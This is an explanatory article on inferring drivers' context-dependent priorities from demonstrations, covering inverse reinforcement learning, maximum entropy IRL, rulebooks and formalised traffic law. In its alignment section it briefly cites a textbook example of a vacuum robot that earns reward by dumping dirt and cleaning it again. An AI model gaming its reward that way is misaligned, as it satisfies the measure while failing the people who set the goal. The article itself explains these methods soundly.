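# Learning context-dependent human priorities from observed behaviour

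## What does it mean to learn priorities by watching people?

Learning priorities from observation is the machine learning problem of using records of what people do to infer how much each of their concerns matters to them when those concerns conflict. Driving is a good test case because drivers constantly trade one concern against another, in public and mostly without thinking about it.

Suppose a driver uses the same street every day (the figures are invented). On Sunday she drives the 200 metres past the school at 50 km/h, which takes about 14 seconds. On Monday morning, with children on the pavement, she slows to 30 km/h and takes 24 seconds. She then comes up behind a cyclist. She could pass at once with half a metre to spare, but she waits eight seconds for a gap in the oncoming traffic and leaves a metre and a half. When she reaches a parked van, again with traffic coming the other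 way, she goes straight past with half a metre to spare. Finally, an ambulance comes up behind her with its siren on, and she pulls over and stops, losing perhaps twenty seconds to help a patient she doesn't know.

She gives up time around the children, the cyclist and the ambulance for something that matters more in those situations than in others. She would not slow down for an empty pavement, wait behind a van or stop for an ordinary car.

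A recording of this drive is a *demonstration*, an example of human behaviour from which a machine learns. Some writers use the word more narrowly. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) reserves it for recordings that include the person's actions as well as the situations they passed through. A car that logs its pedal and steering inputs produces such a recording, while a roadside camera captures only where the car went.

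*Features* are the measurable aspects of the situation that may matter to the driver, such as her speed, the distance to the nearest child, and the *passing distance* (the sideways gap between a bicycle and the vehicle overtaking it). *Context* means the circumstances that change how much a feature matters. For example, a gap of half a metre is plenty beside a van but far too little beside a cyclist.

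A *reward function* is a formula that scores outcomes or actions and represents what the person is trying to achieve. In its simplest form, it multiplies each feature by a number, called its weight, and adds up the results. A *priority* is the weight on one concern relative to others when they conflict. By waiting behind the cyclist, the driver showed that an extra metre of passing distance was worth at least eight seconds to her. Beside the van, she could have gained the same metre by waiting, but she didn't. Even in this simple picture, a change in behaviour does not prove a change in priorities. She may care about children just as much on Sunday as on Monday, and slow down on Monday only because that is when they are there.

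A *norm* is a standard of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow, whether or not anyone has written it down. Making way for the ambulance is a norm, and other drivers would criticise anyone who blocked it. A *constraint* is a limit on acceptable behaviour. It is hard if the driver never crosses it for any reason (hitting a child) and soft if she crosses it when something else matters more (straying over the centre line to give a cyclist room).

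### Copying the action or inferring the reason

One way to learn from this driver is to copy her. *Imitation learning* trains a system to reproduce the actions people took in similar situations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, adjusts the system until its steering and braking match the driver's in the recorded situations. ALVINN, a neural network that Pomerleau described in 1989, learned to follow a lane this way. Networks have grown much deeper since, but the principle has not changed, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a review of automated driving. The system is still limited to imitating the actions in its training data.

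*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system is given the reward function and finds by trial and error the behaviour that scores best. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe copying as learning "how" an expert does a task and IRL as learning "why". They class both as imitation learning in a broad sense, since both begin with demonstrations, but the contrast is clearer if "imitation" means only the copying of actions.

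The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the difference with an expert's routes across a city. Behaviour cloning learns the turn the expert took at a particular intersection, while IRL looks for the reward that best explains the routes. If one of those roads later closes, the recorded turn is no help, but a learned preference for short or quiet routes can still be used to choose a detour.

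The same reasoning applies to a street the system has never seen, such as one with a parked ice-cream van but no school or warning sign. A system that has learned to brake at school signs would have no reason to slow down there, whereas one that has learned that the driver gives up time to be able to stop for a child would. The reason for braking also stays the same when the vehicle changes. A loaded lorry that brakes where a small car braked will stop too late, but a planner given the lorry's stopping distance can work out the earlier braking point. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) states the general problem that directly transferring observed behaviour can fail when the new setting has different dynamics or extra constraints.

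Economists reached a similar position independently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with structural econometrics, which also infers preferences from choices people make over time. One of its examples is car tax in Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that past data could hardly show what a lower rate would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish car owners want, then computed how they would buy and trade cars under tax rates without precedent. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. This is a forecast, but a model that only copied past purchases could not have produced it.

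Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that a trained imitator can also cope with unseen cases if they share enough structure with the recorded ones. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher who worked on IRL at Berkeley, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018) that every learning method has some bias that governs how it extends to new cases, and that the bias in IRL is to model the person as pursuing a goal. This assumption is reasonable for someone who waits behind a cyclist but poor for someone who is daydreaming. Even a perfect record of goal-directed behaviour usually fits many reward functions, which, as Lazzati and Metelli stress, can lead to different behaviour in a new setting, so the learner must find the right reason for the behaviour before it can apply that reason to an unseen street.

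The approach has worked at scale in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route quality improved by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world use of IRL. But choosing a route is much easier than passing a cyclist, because the trade-offs unfold over minutes and nobody has to react to a child.

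### From Russell's proposal to the toy highway

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed the problem in a 1998 conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended the algorithms for teaching a machine a skill by example and for finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising. They also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. To choose among them, they used a rule of thumb that favours a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

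*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced the example of driving. They wrote that a highway driver balances following distance, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Both of them could drive, but neither believed he could write down how much weight each factor should get. Engineers in that position tend to adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. Abbeel and Ng proposed learning the weights from demonstrations instead. They based this on what they acknowledged was a presupposition of reinforcement learning, that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

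Their first test supported it, but under favourable conditions. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 squares into 64 blocks and hid rewards in a few of them. A simulated expert with access to the rewards then moved around the grid. The IRL learner came close to the expert's score with far fewer sample paths than the other methods needed. One of those methods repeated the expert's action on any square where the expert had been observed, and moved at random everywhere else. This is about as weak as imitation can be, and a modern network would do better by interpolating. The true reward was also built as a weighted sum of features that the IRL learner already had.

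The second test was a toy highway. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could only choose a lane or leave the road on either side. One of the authors drove it for two minutes in each of five styles. The learner received the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane, and had to find weights that reproduced each style. Some of the weights Abbeel and Ng reported appear below. A positive weight means the learned driver favours what is listed, and a negative weight means the driver avoids it.

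| Style demonstrated | Weight on collisions | Weight on right lane | Weight on middle lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, then prefer lanes further right | −0.077 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | −0.106 | 0.093 | −0.039 |
| Right lane nasty: drive off-road, return to hit cars | 0.108 | 0.059 | −0.067 |
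| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.009 | −0.510 | 0.813 |

As one would hope, the learned weight on collisions is negative in both nice styles, positive in both nasty ones, and close to zero for the driver who ignored the other cars. The learned driving resembled the demonstrations, more closely in some styles than in others. In the nice style, demonstrator and learner both spent about 60 per cent of the time in the right lane. In the nasty style, the demonstrator spent 47 per cent of the time there and the learner 58. Abbeel and Ng picked each learned driver by inspecting the candidates that the algorithm produced. They noted that their theory guarantees performance close to the demonstrator's, but not that the learned weights are the true ones.

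The experiment is only a start on learning priorities that shift with context. Each driving style had its own fixed weights, and the experimenter switched between styles. The highway had no schools, cyclists or ambulances, and the driver could not slow down for anyone because the speed was fixed. The test did show that two minutes of watching can be enough to tell a driver who avoids collisions from one who seeks them.

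### Values that nobody can fully state

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, took up IRL because what people want is also hard to write down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces this worry to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure we gave it the purpose we really desire. People are bad at specifying that purpose, as King Midas was when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

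Broad statements of purpose don't help much either. Abbeel and Ng remarked that the true reward in driving is perhaps just "our personal happiness", but a computer can't use that goal until someone expresses it in terms of lanes, speeds and distances. Watching people offers a way around this. A driver who could never list her weights still acts on them every morning outside the school, and a machine might infer them from her behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention self-driving cars among the systems that need to make the right trade-offs.

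They also argue that plain IRL is not enough. First, a robot that adopts the reward function it infers could watch someone make coffee every morning and come to want coffee itself, when it should learn only that the person wants coffee. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the satisfaction of the person's wants, whatever they turn out to be. Second, IRL assumes the person is simply doing the task well, as if no robot were there, which is often a poor way to teach it. In one of their examples, a robot watched an expert go efficiently to the best spot on a map and learned little besides where that spot was. It learned more about the whole map from a demonstration designed to teach, which visited other good spots on the way. Their proposal, cooperative IRL, treats learning as a game in which only the human knows the reward function at the start, but both human and robot are rewarded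 according to it. Drivers outside a school are trying to get to work, not to teach, so a machine that learns from them is limited to what their driving happens to reveal.

### Doing, wanting and approving

The phrase "learning human values" easily obscures the differences between what people do, what they want and what they think is right. For example, a driver passes a school at 45 km/h where the limit is 30. She wants to get to work on time without hurting anyone, and she may have misjudged how well driving at 45 serves those aims. If asked what is right, she may well say that everyone, including her, should keep to 30.

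Imitation learning copies what she does, so a good imitator will also drive at 45. IRL is used to infer what she wants from what she does, on the assumption that her actions at least roughly serve her wants. Neither method has direct access to what she approves of. The same distinction applies to groups. A *descriptive norm* is what most people in a group do, and an *injunctive norm* is what they approve or disapprove of. If most drivers pass the school at 45 and most of them think it wrong, the two norms conflict.

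In the Future of Life Institute interview, the host, Lucas Perry, suggested that AI safety researchers see IRL as an empirical route to descriptive ethics, meaning an account of the values people in fact hold. Hadfield-Menell accepted that as one way to put it, then offered his more modest version, a model of behaviour with a goal built in. The modest version is safer because a goal that explains someone's behaviour need not be one they would defend, or even one they have. When one of the researchers in the highway experiment spent two minutes ramming other cars, the algorithm put a weight of 0.234 on collisions. That weight fits the way he drove, but his goal was to test an algorithm, and he and his co-author described some of the styles as "highly unsafe driving".

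## Why are these priorities hard to write as rules?

Traffic law also covers what the driver does outside the school, behind the cyclist and in front of the ambulance. If the law contained all her priorities, someone could program them into a car without needing to observe any drivers.

### The law on schools, cyclists and ambulances

California's standard speed limit beside a signposted school is 25 mph (40 km/h), though local authorities can set a lower one. It applies while children are going to or leaving school, during school hours or the noon recess, and also beside unfenced school grounds while children are using them. This condition matches the danger more closely than fixed hours would, but somebody has to judge whether it holds, such as whether one late pupil at half past ten counts. Many places post fixed hours instead, which removes the doubt but means the limit doesn't apply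 during a Saturday school fair. Neither kind of rule specifies how far below the limit to drive when a child chases a ball towards the kerb.

Traffic rules give specific distances for passing cyclists. Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, require at least 1.5 metres in town and 2 metres elsewhere. France requires at least 1 metre in town and 1.5 metres elsewhere, and the British Highway Code recommends at least 1.5 metres at up to 30 mph and more at higher speeds. These are minimums, so a driver still has to decide how much more room to give a child on a wobbling bicycle.

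Drivers in California must respond to an approaching ambulance with its siren on by pulling over to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stopping until it has passed. In Germany, everyone else must immediately clear a path however the street allows. Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to take appropriate action to let the ambulance pass while obeying all traffic signs. The Californian rule is the easiest of the three to program, but on a narrow street with cars parked along the right, a driver who stops beside them may block the ambulance.

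### Where the wording runs out

Some of the trouble is vague wording. German motorway drivers may pass a slow queue on the right, but only at a "slightly higher" speed. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, had to give a computer a number for this, and chose a difference of less than 5.55 metres per second (20 km/h). They also had to define a safe following distance. Their formula is

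d = v²/(2a) − u²/(2b) + vt

where v and u are the speeds of the following and leading cars, a and b are how hard each can brake, and t is the follower's reaction time. With their settings (a = 10 m/s², b = 10.5 m/s², t = 0.3 s), two cars travelling at 120 km/h need a gap of about 13 metres. With a reaction time of one second, which is more realistic for a person, they need 36. A legal duty to keep a sufficient distance doesn't tell a programmer which figure to use.

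Exceptions are a separate problem, because new ones keep arising. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists twenty rules that German courts have derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. A vehicle's load must not overhang the line unless the driver has stowed it properly, keeping it on the near side would endanger traffic on the right, and oncoming traffic is safe. A driver must not cross the line to identify someone whose offence did no harm. Another rule is simply that drivers may cross the line in exceptional cases, which leaves room for more rules.

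Rules also conflict. Suppose a driver can give a cyclist 1.5 metres only by crossing a solid line. In France she may straddle the line if she can see far enough ahead. In Britain she may cross it if the road is clear and the cyclist is doing 10 mph or less. In Germany, one of the court-derived rules forbids her to start overtaking where the lane is too narrow to pass without crossing the line. Lawmakers can evidently settle a conflict once they notice it, though not always in the same way.

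An ambulance stuck behind a queue at a red light creates a similar conflict, since the first driver may have to edge over the stop line to let it through. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, includes a rule that a car facing a red light may neither pass the stop line nor be in the intersection. The rule has an exception for right turns at a green arrow sign, but none for ambulances. The three also left out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, partly for lack of space.

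Finally, legality usually has a threshold, whereas danger is a matter of degree. Passing a cyclist at 1.45 metres and passing at 30 centimetres both break a 1.5-metre rule, but only the closer pass is frightening. The stop-sign rule in the same intersection paper requires a car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line. About one vehicle in ten at two recorded German intersections broke it, largely because drivers rolled through slowly or stopped slightly too late. A yes-or-no check does not distinguish these drivers from someone who drives through at 50 km/h.

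### Hart's open texture

Better drafting would fix some of this, but the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that it could never fix all of it. His example is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely won't settle the question. Hart called this the open texture of general rules.

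His first reason was that people who make rules cannot foresee every combination of circumstances. The second, which follows from the first, was that their aims are partly unsettled. The people who banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet was worth excluding cars, but they had never considered whether it was worth spoiling a child's game. When a child brings a toy car, somebody has to weigh quiet against the game and choose, and this choice makes the aim more definite.

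If Hart is right, lawmakers do not have a full list of priorities in mind that they could write out. The same could be true of the driver. She may have no settled view on how long to wait behind a cyclist when an ambulance is somewhere in the distance, in which case no amount of observation would reveal one.

Hart still thought rules were useful. Most cases are plain, and he insisted that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless...' is still a rule". He added that where circumstances vary too much for a fixed rule, the law can use a standard such as due care, which requires people to weigh the harm a precaution would prevent against the burden of taking it. The German law on cyclists combines both approaches by requiring sufficient room and setting a minimum distance in metres.

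### The case for writing them down anyway

Anyone can read a written rule, object to it and check whether a car has followed it. Lawmakers can also change it on a given date. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* that automated cars have to switch promptly to new rules when the law changes, and that obligations differ between countries and even cities. A system that learned only from recordings of driving would keep following the old law until someone retrained it.

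The recordings also contain a lot of bad driving. Maierhofer and colleagues checked their motorway rules against more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from drone recordings of German motorways. About 78 per cent kept to the speed rule and 63 per cent kept a safe distance, so a system that imitated these drivers well would tailgate too. Only 37 per cent obeyed every rule checked, even though each vehicle was recorded for just a few seconds.

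Rules may matter most in rare situations, where there are few recordings to learn from. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, an opinion piece for Streetsblog USA, Tsipursky (2026) argues that a robotaxi can be safer than a human on average and still cause serious trouble when an ambulance needs it to clear an intersection or a police officer waves it through a red light. He wants manufacturers to identify when ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions or with the safety of people outside the car, and to demonstrate what the car will do in each case. He also wants rules for when the car may act alone, when it must slow or stop, and who can override it. Remote operators would have defined powers, and the public would get a plain-language account of how robotaxis behave around first responders, cyclists and school buses.

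This demand is sensible, and it doesn't require anyone to foresee everything, because Tsipursky also asks for a tested default for situations outside the car's normal range. But that default is hard to choose, because even stopping, the obvious candidate, is wrong if the car is in the ambulance's way.

### Ranking the rules

Engineers at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, built a system for deciding which rule gives way when rules conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that scores how badly each possible outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A 45 km/h limit can be written as a penalty that grows with how far and how long the car exceeds 45.

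A rulebook is a set of such rules in order of priority. The order can be partial, which leaves some choices to the manufacturer. If the order is complete, the car compares its options on the highest rule and uses each lower rule only to break ties.

Suppose the car is behind a cyclist doing 18 km/h, beside a solid line that continues for another 200 metres. The oncoming lane is clear. Three rules apply: leave the cyclist 1.5 metres, stay in the lane and avoid delay. The invented figures below show how far each option violates each rule.

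| Option | Missing passing distance | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | 1 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 | 1 m | 0 |
| Wait until the line ends | 0 | 0 | 26 s |

If passing distance ranks highest, then lane keeping, then delay, the first rule excludes squeezing past and the second excludes crossing the line. The car therefore waits, which is the German answer. If delay ranks above lane keeping, the car crosses the line, which is closer to the French answer. If passing distance comes last, the car squeezes past. Censi and colleagues found a similar effect when they planned routes around a stationary vehicle. The route crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane keeping, and it stayed in the lane but passed too close when the order was reversed.

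Under a strict ranking, though, no amount of delay can outweigh a violation of a higher rule. With the German ordering, the car would follow the cyclist for an hour rather than put a wheel over the line for one second. Real drivers will wait eight seconds but not an hour. Censi and colleagues allow designers to merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, which would fix this, but then somebody has to choose the weights. Abbeel and Ng learned weights from demonstrations because of this problem. Censi and colleagues likewise suggest using data on local driving to learn some lower-ranking rules and details such as the minimum clearance, while keeping the safety rules on top.

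The ranking itself can be a serious moral choice. In one experiment, the planner faced two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for it to stop. When it treated all collisions alike, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving left more room to brake. When avoiding collisions for which it would be at fault took priority over avoiding other collisions, it stayed in its lane and hit a wrong-way vehicle at a higher expected speed. Censi and colleagues think that regulators, not engineers, should settle such priorities after a public debate.

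In 2019, nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs that could in principle conflict, but Censi and colleagues propose sorting the rules into a dozen ranked groups, which would settle the priority in most pairs at once. They consider the ranking of the groups open to discussion, except that human safety comes first. So engineers can state priorities clearly in a rulebook, but they still need a way to determine them.

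### From the traffic code to the car

Maierhofer and colleagues use temporal logic to test whether a car has followed a rule over time. Temporal logic adds operators such as "at every moment" and "at some earlier moment" to ordinary logic. Their rule on following distance is roughly that, at every moment, a car must keep the safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane that did not cut in during the last three seconds. They worked from statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, and wrote each rule in plain language for lawyers to check before translating it into a formula.

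One of their rules captures part of the ambulance priority without mentioning ambulances. German motorway drivers in slow traffic must leave a path open for emergency vehicles. In the formal version, this duty begins when at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane are moving at 30 km/h or less. On a wide enough road, a car in the leftmost lane must then keep within 10 centimetres of the lane's left edge, and cars in other lanes must keep as far right as possible. Drivers don't have to hear a siren or guess where the ambulance is heading to follow the rule. The situation never arose in the recordings, so every vehicle counted as complying.

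Formal rules can also help to train a driving system. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, encoded parts of the Highway Code on speed, following distance and giving way. Their model takes in camera images and text and outputs steering and throttle. They first trained it to copy expert driving in a simulator, then rewarded it for obeying the encoded rules and penalised it for departing from the expert. The share of rule checks it passed on new simulated data rose from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent. This is a real improvement, but it was assessed with the same measure used in training. The reward also gives the applicable rules equal weight instead of ranking them, so failing to give way to a pedestrian lowers the reward no more than going slightly too fast.

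Translating a traffic code by hand is slow, so several groups have used language models instead. In *Driving with Regulation*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a system that looks up the rules and guidelines relevant to the car's situation. A language model then separates legal requirements from safety advice and judges whether an action would be lawful and safe. In principle, such a car could drive in another country if it were given that country's rules and guidelines. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of region-specific driving knowledge, includes a twenty-section traffic handbook for each country, which researchers can give to the model being tested.

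It is hard to work out which rules apply to a situation. Jian and colleagues divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and had a small language model match them to traffic situations. Without help, the model found nearly all the applicable situations but added many that did not apply. For example, it tended to assume that any provision mentioning traffic lights was about intersections. The researchers then trained a short set of cues for each of 227 categories of road, object and weather. With these cues, the model scored 0.80 on a combined measure of missed and mistaken matches, where 1 is perfect. The best alternative scored 0.51. The researchers also used their method to monitor 20 automated driving systems in a field test, and more than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles.

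Zin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to turn the twenty solid-line rules into executable logic. It got 15 right when the prompt made it describe the scene before writing any code, compared with 11 and 12 for two simpler methods. It left vague terms undefined, so a safe distance became a condition called "safe_distance" with no number attached, and it did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules took precedence. All three methods also missed the connection between a lane being too narrow and the ban on overtaking there, so they failed on the rule a German driver needs when behind a cyclist.

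In a much larger test, *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 14 models answered about 70,000 multiple-choice questions based on the traffic rules of five countries. Here too, the models did worst on conflicts, where one rule required an action and another forbade it, while human drivers scored above 98 per cent on a sample from every level of difficulty. The models dated from 2025 and included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their successors are much stronger, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. But even a perfect reading of the law cannot supply a ranking where the law contains none. A better score would not show that a model can work out priorities from the law, because Ma and colleagues used a fixed set of priority principles to decide which answers were correct.

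### What is left to judgement

Lawmakers can write down the place, the hours and a maximum speed for a school zone. They can also lower the maximum for rain or poor visibility, as Dagda and colleagues did, if someone picks the numbers. But they can't list everything that ought to make a driver slow down further, such as a child looking at a phone or a gap between parked cars, so a car can obey the limit and still be going much too fast.

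It is easy to write rules for how much space a driver must leave when passing a cyclist and whether the driver may cross a solid line to do so. It is harder to write a rule for how long the driver should wait before passing, because that depends on the view ahead, the traffic behind and how steadily the cyclist is riding. A strict ranking of priorities handles this trade-off badly, and a weighted sum needs weights that no traffic code contains.

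Few people would dispute that giving way to an ambulance matters more than avoiding delay, keeping to lane markings and following most other rules, but less than the safety of people on the road. How to give way depends almost entirely on conditions in the street. The driver has to work out where the ambulance is trying to go, whether the cars beside her will move, and whether to stop where she is or drive on to the next gap.

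## How can a learner work out that priorities change with context?

To learn a driver's weights from recordings, a machine needs a model of how her priorities lead to her behaviour. The model must allow for some inconsistency, because the same driver may pass the same open school at 40 km/h one morning and at 50 the next. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed such a model and tested it on taxi drivers. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* includes the model among the standard methods, and *GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combined it with a learned description of the surrounding lanes to predict where other vehicles will go.

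### Better choices are more likely

Suppose a learner assumed that drivers always choose the best option. If it then saw drivers choose two different speeds on the same street, the only weights that fitted would be ones that made the two speeds exactly equal, such as zero for everything. Ziebart and colleagues assume instead that drivers choose better options more often, and that the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward:

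P(path) = exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ) / Z

A path is a course of action, such as a route across town or a way of driving down one street. Each f is the path's total for one feature, such as the seconds it takes, and each w is the weight on that feature, so the sum in brackets is the path's reward. Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the available paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely. If one path's reward is higher by 1, it is about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and if it is higher by 2, about 7.4 times.

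The exponential form follows from two requirements. First, the model's predictions must match the average feature totals in the recordings. If the recorded drivers average three miles of motorway per trip, the predicted trips must too. Many probability distributions meet this requirement, including some that favour particular paths without support from the data. The second requirement is therefore to pick the distribution with the highest entropy, the one that spreads probability as evenly as possible while still matching the totals. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this distribution as making minimal commitments beyond the constraints.

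The learner starts with a guess at the weights and calculates how likely each path would be. It then compares the predicted total for each feature with the observed one. It raises the weight on motorways if the drivers used them more than predicted, and lowers the weight if they used them less. The size of each adjustment depends on the gap between the two totals, and the learner repeats the process until the gaps close. On a road network, where each turn leads predictably to the next road, this search cannot get stuck on a poor answer.

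A driver can vary her speed along a street in infinitely many ways, so nobody can list every possible trajectory. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead generates a limited set of trajectories that start where the human driver started, and treats them as the alternatives she turned down.

Matching totals also guarantees, by Abbeel and Ng's argument, that the learner will earn about as much reward as the driver, even if its weights are wrong. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out the argument, which assumes that the driver's true reward is a weighted sum of the recorded features. The guarantee no longer applies if her reward also depends on something else.

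Ziebart and colleagues collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They described each route with 22 features covering the type of road, its speed, the number of lanes and the turns. They trained a model on a fifth of the usable trips, then gave it the start and destination of each of the other 7,403 and used it to predict the most likely route. On average, the predicted route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route.

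The taxi model used one set of weights for all 25 drivers at every hour. Ziebart and colleagues planned to add context such as time of day and weather, to explain why drivers avoid a certain road only in the rush hour or a steep one only in winter. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues later reported, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a match of 83 per cent for a version that accounted for time of day, accidents, construction and congestion. The fastest-route model scored almost the same as before, which suggests that the trips were about equally hard to predict. But the comparison was not controlled, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes.

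### A school in the data

A learner that ignores context can go wrong. Suppose drivers can choose only between 40 and 50 km/h. On ordinary streets 80 per cent of them choose 50, but beside an open school only 20 per cent do.

| Street | Choose 50 km/h | Choose 40 km/h | Log-odds of 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 20% | +1.39 |
| Beside an open school | 20% | 80% | −1.39 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. They are useful because Z cancels out when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves

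ln [P(50) / P(40)] = reward(50) − reward(40)

So driving at 50 is worth 1.39 more than driving at 40 on ordinary streets, and 1.39 less beside the open school. The open school therefore shifts the difference by 2.77 (twice the unrounded log-odds of 1.386).

These units are hard to interpret on their own, but the learner can convert them into seconds. Over 200 metres, a driver saves 3.6 seconds by driving at 50 km/h instead of 40. If saving time is the only reason to prefer 50 on an ordinary street, then 3.6 seconds are worth 1.39 units. The effect of the school is twice as large, so drivers weigh it against the faster speed as they would a delay of 7.2 seconds.

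Suppose a learner doesn't account for schools, and a tenth of its data comes from school streets. In that data, 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 per cent of drivers choose 50. The learner has a single weight, on driving at 50. With that weight at zero it predicts 50 per cent, so it raises the weight to about 1.05, where the prediction matches the observed 74 per cent and learning stops. It then predicts 74 per cent everywhere, which is six points too low on ordinary streets and 54 points too high outside the school. Ten times as much data would give the same answer. The guarantee about equal reward no longer holds either. If driving at 40 counts as zero, the drivers get an average reward of 0.97 by their own standards, while a car that followed the learner's predictions would get 0.82.

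The learner can fix this with one more feature, which counts the times someone drives at 50 beside an open school. A feature that only records whether the school is open would not help, because it has the same value at both speeds and cancels out. In the data, a tenth of drives pass an open school and a fifth of those are at 50, so the combination occurs on 2 per cent of drives. A learner that ignores the school predicts 7.4 per cent. This gap pushes the weight on the new feature down, which lets the general weight on driving at 50 rise. The weights settle at −2.77 and +1.39, and the predictions are then right on both kinds of street. The weights show how much the open school affects the choice of speed, but not why, since fear of a speed camera could produce the same numbers.

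### Separate rewards or shifting weights

Any sensible method would work with two speeds and one school. But a real street also has weather, darkness, parked cars and cyclists, and the number of combinations of these conditions soon exceeds the number of recorded drives.

The simplest approach is to learn a separate reward function for each context. According to *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Shimosaka and colleagues used several reward functions in this way to predict driving in diverse environments. Separate reward functions can represent any change in priorities, but the learner must fit each one using only the data from its context. It would have to learn again for school streets that drivers dislike hitting the car in front. Ten circumstances that are each present or absent produce 1,024 combinations,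 most of which would have little or no data.

Alternatively, a learner can keep one reward function and make its weights depend on the context. In the school example, the weight on driving at 50 becomes 1.39 − 2.77c, where c is 1 if a school is open and 0 if not. The learner can use data from all the ordinary streets to estimate the 1.39, and needs the school streets only to estimate the adjustment. With ten circumstances, it needs eleven numbers for each feature instead of 1,024. But it has to assume that the adjustments add up, which would be wrong if, say, drivers hardly slowed for rain or a school alone but slowed a great deal for both together.

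Nishi and Shimosaka (2020), in *Fine-Grained Driving Behavior Prediction via Context-Aware Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied context-dependent weights to driving on residential roads, where a pedestrian or cyclist may appear without warning. They found that an ordinary IRL model learned imprecisely when drivers changed their strategy with the weather, the time of day, the width of the road and the direction of traffic. Their reward function is multilinear (linear in each input while the others stay fixed), so a circumstance can change both the weight on a feature and the influence of other circumstances. They tested it on 141 km of real driving, and it predicted defensive driving even in situations it had not encountered before. Many combinations of weather, hour and road must be rare or missing in such a short record, so there would have been little data for learning a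 separate reward for each.

*Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches. Each norm has its own reward function, which stays the same in every context, and a trained neural network sets the norms' weights at each moment so that they add up to one. For example, a car might have separate rewards for making good time, giving cyclists room and clearing a path for ambulances. The sound of a siren would shift most of the weight to the ambulance reward.

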